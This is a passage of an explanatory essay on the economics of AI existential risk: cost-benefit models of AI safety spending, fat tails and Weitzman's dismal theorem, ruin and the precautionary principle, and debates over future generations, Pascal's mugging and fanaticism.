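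Economists have rarely done these calculations, even though they look simple. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, suggests why in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. He says that economists mostly study shocks that end in recovery, and that their tools work best for small changes and for risks with known probabilities. The standard formula for social welfare adds up people's well-being year by year, with less weight on later years. Leigh multiplies each year's well-being by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 from the moment of extinction.

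Leigh also gives reasons why governments and companies would spend too little even if they accepted the calculation. A country that makes AI safer protects every other country too, so each can hope another will pay. Companies earn money from more capable AI, while most of the benefit of safer AI goes to other people. Politicians get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen. Future generations have the most to lose, but they can't vote or buy insurance.

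### The same tools in favour of taking the risk

Cost-benefit analysis can also support accepting a risk of extinction, because advanced AI might make people much richer and help them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asked how long a society should keep using an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

The rule for when to stop using AI is similar to the rule for safety spending. With each additional year of AI, society gains 10% in consumption but loses 1% of the value of life. Jones expresses that value as v, the worth of a year of life divided by annual consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Society should continue until v reaches 10, when the loss (1% × v) equals the 10% gain.

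How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists call γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 is as good as going from $80,000 to $160,000. When γ is 2 or 3, further gains matter much less and well-being has a ceiling, so as people get richer, another year of life becomes more attractive than another increase in consumption.

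| γ | Consumption when society stops (today = 1) | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

At γ = 1, the society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold increase in living standards. At γ = 2, it accepts much less risk. Today's well-being is then 6 on the model's scale and the upper limit is 7, so even an instant jump to infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

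If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, v is already too high and the society should never start using AI, whichever γ it uses. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", but at γ = 1, switching from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all.

The evidence on γ weighs against the cautious rows, as Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pointed out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* Studies have found that when income rises by 1%, the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's formula, that implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. With γ in that range, v never rises above 6, so at a yearly risk of 1% the society would go on using AI until it was almost certainly extinct, which few people would accept. One reply is that these studies compare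 people at today's incomes and may be a poor guide to how much anyone would value a 55-fold increase.

Longer lives change the result more than higher consumption does. An AI that can speed up growth might also find cures for cancer and heart disease, and Jones points out that this benefit is measured in the same units as the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 2% chance of dying each year, which gives them 50 more years on average. If AI halves that chance, they can expect 100 more years. Even after a one-time 25% chance that the AI kills everyone, the average is 75 years, still more than 50. In his August 2025 slides, Jones reports that without gains in lifespan, a society with a γ of 2 or 3 should accept a one-time risk of about 2% or less. If AI would cut death rates in half, a society with a γ of 3 should accept about 25%.

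Other economists have reached mixed results with similar methods. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers futures with advanced AI that range from explosive growth to extinction. According to Leigh, it finds that even a low probability of extinction can justify substantial spending on safety, and that with some settings the typical person would prefer that nobody develop such AI.

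Jones's two papers also treat paying for safety and deciding how much to use AI as separate choices, which governments may not be able to do. In the 2025 paper, people pay for safety and AI arrives regardless, while in the earlier one they choose only how much to use it. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If safety rules delayed a cure for cancer, a full analysis would have to count the people who died waiting for it. A delay could also be useful, because society might learn more about the danger in the meantime. Jones cites a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that adopting a powerful technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible.

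### When everyone dies at once

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks that they face separately. For example, a driver pays more for a safer car, and if the driver still dies, the rest of society continues. Critics doubt that the same value applies to a larger risk that would kill everyone at once.

The size of the risk is the easier problem. Most people could not pay $10 million to escape certain death, so the price per unit of risk can't stay the same as the risk grows. Jones's model allows for this, because each extra dollar that people give up hurts more than the last. This is one reason the baseline answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP, while his rougher calculation without this effect gives 40%. The baseline policy also reduces the risk by a fairly small amount, a third of a percentage point over ten years, or about 1 in 3,000 per year.

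The analysis is harder when everyone dies together. To use the standard figure, Jones has to assume that the cost of extinction is the sum of the costs of the individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on his paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but questions this assumption. She tests it on asteroids, which can also kill everyone and which governments already spend money to stop.

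Chevalier estimates that without any defences, the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a large part of it would be about 2.4 in a million each year. She guesses that US efforts since 2015, including a mission that changed an asteroid's path in 2022, have halved this. Over ten years, that lowers the chance by about 12 in a million, which in a population of 340 million saves about 4,000 lives on average. At a generous estimate, the government spent $3 billion on these efforts, or about $0.75 million per life, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's model.

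The true gap is probably smaller. Chevalier's calculation counts a strike by a "city-killer" asteroid anywhere in the country as the death of the whole population. If we count only asteroids that could end civilisation, the cost rises to about $1.2 million per life. She also assumes that further spending would have worked as well as the first $3 billion. If the most useful projects came first, a government that valued a life at $7.5 million might still have stopped where it did.

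Even so, the figure is low, and Chevalier suggests two possible reasons. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Or they may care a great deal about extinction but find it hard to judge very small probabilities, so politicians feel little pressure to spend. She cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% opposed it, which fits the second explanation better. Free-riding could also keep spending low, since a country that deflects an asteroid protects people who paid nothing. If politics is the cause, the asteroid budget reflects how governments behave rather than what survival is worth.

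Defenders of Jones's approach can also argue from one person's point of view. Someone who cares only about their own life should value avoiding a 1% chance of death the same whether or not everyone else would die too. If they also care about their children, or about work they hoped would outlast them, extinction is worse than an ordinary death, and the sum of individual values would be a minimum estimate of the value of preventing it. But people may pay for safety partly for the sake of those who would grieve for them or who depend on their income, and extinction would leave nobody in that position. No one has measured what people would pay to avoid dying together as opposed to dying separately, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

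The method is also of little use for existential catastrophes that people survive. Lashkari mentions extreme concentration of economic and political power as one possibility. In a permanent dystopia of the kind Ord describes, people would still be alive, so the value of a statistical life would not measure most of what they had lost.

A final difficulty is that cost-benefit analysis judges policies by their average results. In the baseline, Jones's AI policy would save about 1.1 million American lives on average, but it has roughly a 1-in-300 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. A government could also save 1.1 million lives with safer roads and cleaner air, and it would see deaths fall year by year. Cost-benefit analysis treats the two programmes as equally good. Leigh notes that Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", an argument about fat tails, also supports taking catastrophic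 risks very seriously, but Jones's calculation relies instead on the ordinary average, which makes sense for road deaths because governments face so many of them.

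## The case that fat tails and ruin defeat expected-loss reasoning

Some critics argue that the average that cost-benefit analysis relies on may not exist for the worst catastrophes, because the possible losses grow faster than their probabilities fall. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change. Nassim Taleb and four co-authors, whose main example was genetically modified crops, argued instead that averages mislead when one of the outcomes is ruin, a loss after which continuing, learning or recovering is impossible.

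### How an average can be infinite

Suppose deaths per accident in some industry follow a Pareto distribution that starts at one death, allowing fractions of a death to keep the arithmetic simple. With a shape parameter of 2, doubling the death toll divides the chance of exceeding it by four. Accidents that kill two to four people are twice as deadly as those that kill one to two, but a quarter as likely, so they add half as much to the average. Successive bands, each covering a doubling of the death toll, add 1, ½, ¼ and so on, for an average of 2 deaths per accident.

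A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if its shape number, or exponent, is greater than 1. When the exponent is exactly 1, each band of death tolls is twice as deadly as the one before and half as likely, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, about 0.7 deaths. Because there is no last band, the mean is infinite. When the exponent is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

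Real death tolls have a ceiling, since no accident can kill more people than there are. The ceiling makes every average finite, but with a fat enough tail the average depends on where the ceiling is:

| Largest possible death toll | Average deaths, shape 2 | Average deaths, shape 1 | Average deaths, shape 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 8 | 62 |
| 1 million | 2 | 15 | 2,000 |
| 8 billion | 2 | 24 | 179,000 |
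| No limit | 2 | infinite | infinite |

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered how much the world's consumption might grow or shrink over about two centuries, after subtracting the damage from climate change. He measured the change on a logarithmic scale, so a fall from 100% to 10% of today's level counts the same as a fall from 10% to 1%.

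Economists could treat extreme falls as practically impossible if they knew that this change followed a normal curve and knew its standard deviation, but they have to estimate the standard deviation from limited evidence. Ten mild observations could come from a curve with a small standard deviation, or from one with a large standard deviation that happened to produce ten mild values. A forecast should therefore average over all the standard deviations that fit the evidence. The large ones get little weight, but they make extreme falls so much more likely that they determine the tail. The resulting curve, called a Student-t distribution, has a fat tail even though each normal curve in the average has a thin one.

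If the standard deviation is estimated from ten observations rather than known, the chance of a result more than six standard deviations below the mean rises from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 15,000. With 100 observations it is about 1 in 60 million, so more data help, but no finite amount makes the tail thin. *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007), an earlier draft, gives the general principle that the rarer an event is, the less certain we are of its probability, because the data contain so few examples.

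The theorem also relies on the marginal utility of consumption in a disaster, meaning how much people would value a little extra. This depends on γ, the same measure of risk aversion as in Jones's model. When γ is 2, as in Weitzman's examples, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times more valuable. The average of marginal utility over all possible futures is called expected marginal utility.

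Far out in the tail that ten observations produce, doubling the number of tenfold falls in consumption divides the probability by about 1,000. Going from one tenfold fall to two makes an extra dollar 100 times more valuable, which does not make up for the lower probability. But going from two to four makes it 10,000 times more valuable, and going from four to eight makes it 100 million times more valuable. From then on, worse outcomes add more and more to the average, so expected marginal utility is infinite. Under a normal curve, the probabilities would fall fast enough to keep it finite. With stronger risk aversion (a higher γ), this growth starts sooner, but in Weitzman's model expected marginal utility is infinite for any constant γ above zero.

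Taken literally, the result means that people today should give up almost anything for one guaranteed extra dollar in the distant future. To avoid this, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption that represents death. He derives this floor from the value of life, much as Jones does when he puts a value on extinction. If λ is the value of life measured in years of consumption, and γ is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Weitzman takes λ to be roughly 100 for one person, which puts the floor at about 1%. He thinks λ should be much higher for civilisation or all life on Earth. A λ of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%.

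The floor makes expected marginal utility finite, but the dismal theorem is that, for any finite amount of data, it still grows without limit as λ rises. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman calculates that at λ = 1,000, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33% at λ = 100 and 98% at λ = 10,000.

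Weitzman did not recommend spending on that scale. He asked whether a precautionary principle of this kind would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and said he did not know how much extra caution it justified. He advised putting less effort into refining the most likely forecasts and more into studying the worst cases and finding ways to make them less likely.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's answer

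The Yale economist William Nordhaus agreed that rare disasters can matter a great deal, but thought the dismal theorem needed very special assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explains the issue with a building code. An engineer who plans only for earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance might find that houses should stand 100 metres from the fault. The engineer then lowers the cutoff to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on, repeating the analysis each time. In many cases the safe distance soon levels off. In a case like the one the theorem describes, it keeps rising, to 200 metres, 400 metres, a kilometre and beyond.

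For that to happen, the tail has to be very fat compared with people's aversion to risk. In a simplified model, Nordhaus gives a Pareto tail to the level of consumption instead of its logarithm. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below 1/x of its normal level is x⁻ᵏ, and γ measures risk aversion. When consumption is 1/x of normal, an extra dollar is worth x^γ times as much as usual. By the same reasoning as for the accidents, the dollar's average value is finite only if k is greater than γ.

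Nordhaus estimated the exponent k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for falls of more than about 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concluded that γ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus defines the exponent one way in his model and another way in his data. With a single definition, γ would have to be only 3, or about 2.4 for the largest falls, which is not far above Weitzman's 2. The figure for the largest falls is also imprecise, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. These collapses also happened while the world economy was still working, so they may be a poor guide to a disaster that strikes everywhere at once.

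Nordhaus's other main objection is that the usual formula, with γ above 1 and without Weitzman's floor, treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society that followed the formula would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus would treat zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

He also points out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, they would add to the expected loss without giving a government any reason to act differently. He argues that physical evidence can sometimes cap the tail. He concludes from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12 °C. No similar record sets a limit on what AI could do.

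Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of these criticisms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He accepts that an economist can easily remove the infinity by capping the loss, cutting off the tail or choosing a different utility function. The amount people should pay is then finite, but it depends on exactly how the economist removed the infinity. The accident table shows the same pattern. At shape 0.5, raising the ceiling from 1 million deaths to 8 billion raises the average from 2,000 to 179,000, while at shape 2 the ceiling hardly matters. Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses the same type of utility function in his own climate models. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's policy advice may also depend on an arbitrary choice.

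*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reviews the debate. Several economists had objected that even if the first dollar sent to the future has infinite value, it does not follow that we should send every dollar. A person dying of thirst might give anything for the first glass of water but not for the hundredth. Millner replies that the objection assumes the dollar is certain to arrive. Climate policy only changes the odds of different futures, and in that case the value can still be infinite even for large programmes.

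Other critics had questioned the fat tail itself. Weitzman has to assume which standard deviations are plausible before looking at the data. He chose one standard way of representing ignorance, but Millner notes that another equally standard way leads to a thin tail. Millner still thinks the fat-tail assumption can be defended on other grounds, and that only the objection to the utility function holds up. If there is a limit to how bad a disaster can be, expected utility is finite however fat the tail is. Someone then has to set that limit, and Millner shows that this can be difficult even when every individual has one, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total for society.

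### Whether the theorem applies to extinction

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among disasters that might be comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" among exotic possibilities, but neither analyses these dangers. The theorem also does not transfer easily to extinction, because it is about losses that can always get worse, whereas the number of deaths cannot exceed the whole population.

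If extinction has probability p and causes a finite loss L, it adds p × L to the expected loss, and a government can compare this amount with the cost of prevention. If extinction is infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite for any p above zero. Millner makes the same point about zero consumption, which produces infinite losses in the standard formula whenever γ is at least 1, with or without a fat tail. Treating extinction as infinitely bad also makes the expected loss infinite for the asteroid with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of hitting Earth and for every policy that leaves any chance of extinction, so an analyst cannot use expected loss to rank those policies.

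A fat tail cannot push the expected loss from extinction above the ceiling L, so the main question is how large L is. Some people would set L at the value of 8 billion lives. Someone who counts all future generations might set no limit, and then the expected loss can again be infinite. Millner adds that the welfare formula in this debate follows the consumption of a typical person and leaves out changes in population, so it was not designed to measure extinction.

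Fat tails can still mislead an analyst who relies on past data. In the accident example with shape 0.5 and a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, half of the average of 179,000 deaths comes from a 1-in-89,000 chance that an accident kills everyone. A record of a thousand accidents would probably include no accident close to that size.

Weitzman thought astronomers could estimate asteroid risk fairly well from orbits and past impacts, whereas nobody had much evidence about extreme warming. AI seems closer to climate change, because nobody has seen a society build machines more capable than its members. Weitzman was more worried about climate change than about the other disasters on his list, though he called this "little more than raw intuition".

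### A threshold model of AI losses

Weitzman's fat tail comes from ignorance. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, suggests that AI systems themselves might produce one. In this model, a quantity α varies at random. It might stand for computing power, a system's autonomy or the strength of an attack on its safeguards. While α is below a critical threshold, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Above the threshold, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a new state, possibly far away, where the loss may be very large.

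Whether the losses have a fat tail depends on what happens just past the threshold. Perrier's theorem assumes that the loss grows without limit as α approaches the threshold from above. Suppose the loss is 1/√e, where e is how far α is past the threshold. The loss is then more than 10 when e is less than 0.01, and more than 20 when e is less than 0.0025. If α is equally likely to land anywhere near the threshold, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a factor of four each time that loss doubles, which gives a Pareto tail with shape 2.

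But in the paper's own working example, the distance of the jump is proportional to √e, where e is how far α has moved past the threshold, so the loss starts near zero and grows with e. If the loss equals √e, a loss of 10 requires an e of 100, and a loss of 20 requires an e of 400. The losses then have a fat tail only if α has one too, which means α often overshoots the threshold by a huge amount.

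Perrier has no data on how α varies or how losses respond to it, and does not specify what α would measure in a real AI system. The model therefore shows which assumptions would lead to fat-tailed losses, but not whether they hold for AI. Perrier's practical advice is to look for such thresholds and keep systems well below them, which would be sensible even if the tail were thin.

### Ruin and repeated exposure

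The argument from ruin applies even when the average is finite. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and can bet any amount on each toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting everything on every toss gives the highest expected final amount, about $3,800 after 20 tosses. But that whole average comes from the one sequence in which all 20 tosses land heads, which has a chance of about 1 in 27,000, and any other sequence leaves the gambler with nothing.

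One reply is that the gambler should maximise expected well-being instead of expected money. If γ is 1, the best bet is 20% of the gambler's money on each toss, and the gambler never goes broke. This is because the formula treats having no money as infinitely bad, which also leads to unlimited spending on Nordhaus's asteroid.

Small risks of ruin also accumulate. If an activity has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin each year, the chance of ruin is about 63% over 1,000 years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and more than 99% over 5,000 years. A single town that took this risk for 1,000 years would probably be destroyed, whereas 1,000 separate towns that each took it for one year would lose one town on average, and the others could learn from the disaster.

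The arithmetic could matter for AI if developers keep releasing more powerful systems. If each release had an independent 0.1% chance of causing extinction, 20 releases would carry a total risk of about 2%, and 1,000 releases would carry about 63%.

These figures assume that the risk stays the same. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance of ruin over all future time would be only about 18%. The figures also assume that the 0.1% comes from randomness rather than ignorance. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the activity carries a 1% yearly risk, and a 90% chance that it is completely safe. The average risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the chance of ruin over 1,000 years is about 10%, because a safe activity stays safe however often people repeat it.

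Expected-loss reasoning can deal with repeated exposure if the analyst counts the whole loss. Suppose an activity has a 0.1% yearly risk of ruin and benefits worth 1% of a year's consumption. An analyst who counts only the consumption lost in the year of the disaster puts the expected loss at 0.1% of a year's consumption and approves the activity. If the disaster would also destroy the next 999 years of consumption, the expected loss is 0.1% × 1,000, or a full year's consumption, which is 100 times the benefit. The arithmetic of ruin is therefore a reason not to judge each year separately, but it doesn't show that multiplying probability by loss is wrong.

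### The precautionary principle

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued that if an action has a suspected risk of causing severe harm to everyone, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. The people proposing the action would bear the burden of proof. Taleb and colleagues wanted to limit the principle to harms that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. They applied it to genetically modified crops, whose effects could spread through ecosystems worldwide, but thought ordinary risk management was enough for nuclear power plants, where even a very bad accident would be local.

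Weitzman reached the opposite conclusion about those crops. He argued that nature has tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years, so artificial ones bred for human purposes are unlikely to take over in the wild. He therefore considered a disaster from them extremely unlikely. Both sides worried about fat tails and irreversible harm, but they disagreed about the biology. People applying a rule against suspected ruin still have to decide which suspicions are reasonable.

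The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because every option carries risks. If a government bans a new medicine that might be dangerous, patients may die for lack of it. The principle seems to forbid both approving the medicine and banning it.

Forgoing AI could also lead to ruin. Advanced AI might help scientists stop a pandemic that would otherwise destroy civilisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe this century without AI, and that AI would reduce this to 1% but add a separate 1% risk. The total risk with AI would then be about 2%. A rule against any suspected risk of ruin would reject both options, while comparing the probabilities favours AI. If AI added a 4% risk instead, the comparison would favour going without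 it.

Taleb and colleagues answer the charge of paralysis by noting that most risks do not threaten everyone. A person who crosses the road may die, but humanity will not, so the principle doesn't apply. This is a good answer when the status quo is safe for humanity as a whole, but it is less helpful when both building AI and not building it could end in ruin. They could still point to humanity's long record of surviving natural dangers, but that record doesn't cover engineered pandemics, which are as new as AI.

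Sunstein supports a narrower form of precaution, an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He still wants governments to consider the cost of precautions and the new risks they create.

### More than one catastrophe

Even when every probability is known, assessing catastrophes one at a time can give the wrong answer. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found that when a society faces several threats, removing all of them can be a mistake even if removing any one on its own would be worth the cost.

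For example, suppose a society faces three similar threats and has a γ of 2. It would give up as much as 20% of its consumption forever to remove one of them, but removing one costs only 18%. Considered separately, each project passes the test. In Martin and Pindyck's model, however, the benefits add up while the costs multiply:

| Threats removed | Value of the future before costs | Consumption left after paying | Overall result |
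|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 82% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 67% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 55% | 0.96 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Removing one threat is best, and removing all three is worse than doing nothing, because the payments leave the society too poor. This effect is negligible when both costs and benefits are small, but Jones's baseline spending for AI alone is 15.8% of GDP. A government that made similar calculations for pandemics and nuclear war could not simply carry out all three recommendations.

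Removing one extinction threat can make it more valuable to remove another. Suppose two independent threats each have a 20% chance of causing extinction, so humanity has a 64% chance of surviving both. Removing one raises the chance of survival to 80%, a gain of 16 percentage points. Removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of 20 points. Making AI safe is therefore worth more if humanity is likely to survive its other dangers, so an analyst who studies only AI still has to assume something about those dangers.

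## Whether the value of future generations should dominate the calculation

Extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8 billion lives if we count everyone who would otherwise have been born. Some philosophers conclude that preventing an existential catastrophe matters more than preventing any disaster from which humanity could recover, even when the chance of making a difference is tiny. Their conclusion depends on how long humanity would otherwise last and on whether it makes sense to act on very small probabilities.

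### From future lives to maxipok

Bostrom builds on Parfit's point that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, or ten million centuries. If a billion people can live on it at a time, each for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives, over a million for every person alive today. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. If both are possible, he puts the potential at 10⁵² lives or more.

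He then multiplies these numbers by small changes in risk. If an existential catastrophe would cost 10¹⁶ lives, cutting its probability by one millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, saves 100 million lives on average. If the estimate of 10⁵² has only a 1% chance of being right, a cut of 1 in 10²⁰ is still worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom gives the lower figure of 10²⁰ lives, but his own inputs lead to 10³⁰.)

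By this calculation, ordinary tail risks hardly count. A pandemic certain to kill 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, would be a smaller loss than an increase of one millionth of a percentage point in existential risk. Bostrom suggests that even saving a billion lives would matter mainly through its indirect effect on existential risk.

For people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He doesn't treat the rule as absolute, since people have other moral aims too. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, so under maximin people would have to plan as if it were about to happen, which Bostrom says would mean simply enjoying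 the time left.

The argument rests on several ethical assumptions. Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* says that how much priority existential risk deserves depends on four questions. Beckstead's answers are that it is important that people exist in the future, that additional periods of flourishing do not become less valuable as they add up, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. Someone who cares about making people happy but is indifferent to creating happy people would disagree with the first answer.

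Even people who accept all four answers may reject maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that many other ways of improving the far future have about as much expected value as reducing existential risk. Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, but some may be much better than others. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future is worth 100 on average if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Raising the chance to 84% adds 4 to the expected value, and so does raising the average from 100 to 105.

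### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return. You think the chance that the stranger will do this is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The expected value of the offer is then 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁵, or 1,000 happy days, which is far more than the wallet is worth. If you lower your estimate of the chance to 1 in 10³⁰, the stranger can promise more days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, named this problem Pascal's mugging.

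People who maximise expected value and think there is no limit to how good an outcome can be have to hand over the wallet. Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism, the belief that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Bostrom's cut in existential risk of 1 in 10²⁰ is a smaller probability than the chance in this example that the stranger keeps the promise, so anyone who finds the mugging absurd has reason to be suspicious of Bostrom's calculation too.

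*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. In its example, you are about to die but hold a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of 100, then a 99.7% chance of 1,000, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only a thousandth, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

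Beckstead and Thomas prove that only three responses are possible. A reckless person accepts every swap. A timid person refuses at some point, no matter how many years the devil offers for that small drop in probability. Anyone else has to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The simplest reason for timidity is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point more years add almost nothing. Applying such a limit to the number of good lives has strange consequences. If enough people had once flourished in distant galaxies, the universe would already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people here out of extreme poverty would have almost no value.

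Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a timid person who thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. If the 10% gamble instead saved 10,000 people in 99 out of 100 winning cases and 999 in the other, almost everyone would call it better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves no one. Every change was an improvement, yet the timid person has to say that the final gamble is no better than the original.

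Recklessness also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite benefit. Decisions about poverty or pandemics might then depend on remote chances of infinite happiness.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts this kind of conclusion. His main example compares spending $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one person from malaria, with funding research that has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but he argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict a defendant when the fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism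 leads to judgements that are even harder to defend. For example, whether someone should fund one project or another could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which neither project can affect.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replied to Beckstead and Thomas in a blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that formal decision theory stops working when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. This avoids the choice between recklessness and timidity, but a government following his advice would still need some other way to decide how much to spend on existential risk.

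### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to stop future generations from dominating the calculation is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. The threshold is hard to set, and *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives three suggestions. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person. Bostrom's risk reduction of 1 in 100 million would count as zero under Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but not under Monton's. His reduction of 1 in 10²⁰ would count as zero under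 all three.

Whether a risk falls below the threshold can also depend on how somebody describes it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* points out that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is the same as a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. An analyst who applied Buffon's threshold to each minute separately would ignore the whole century's risk. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes further problems. People who ignore a possibility no longer care how far below the threshold its probability is, or how bad the outcome would be. They would also refuse every bet that it will happen, however good the odds.

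A more careful version, tail discounting, avoids the problem with descriptions. The analyst ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Banks that used value at risk similarly ignored the worst 1% of outcomes. Kosonen objects that a series of trades could lead someone who uses tail discounting to pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences.

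But these problems with tiny probabilities may not matter for AI, because the probability of a catastrophe may not be small. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Kosonen argues that such risks are above any reasonable threshold for ignoring small probabilities. Even a tenth of Ord's figure for AI would be 1 in 100, which is far higher than the probability that the mugger in Pascal's mugging is telling the truth.

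A critic can accept this and still point out that one person's chance of making a difference may be tiny, even if the catastrophe is likely. Kosonen thinks this is the strongest small-probability argument for ignoring existential risk, but she argues that it fails when many people can act together. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a million defence stations each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping it. If every station ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, none of them fires and the asteroid hits. If they all fire, the chance of stopping it is over 99.99%. A sensible threshold would therefore have to apply to the whole group's chance of success. Governments can often exceed the threshold alone. The baseline policy in Jones's model reduces the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300, which is well above even Buffon's threshold.

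### When every century is dangerous

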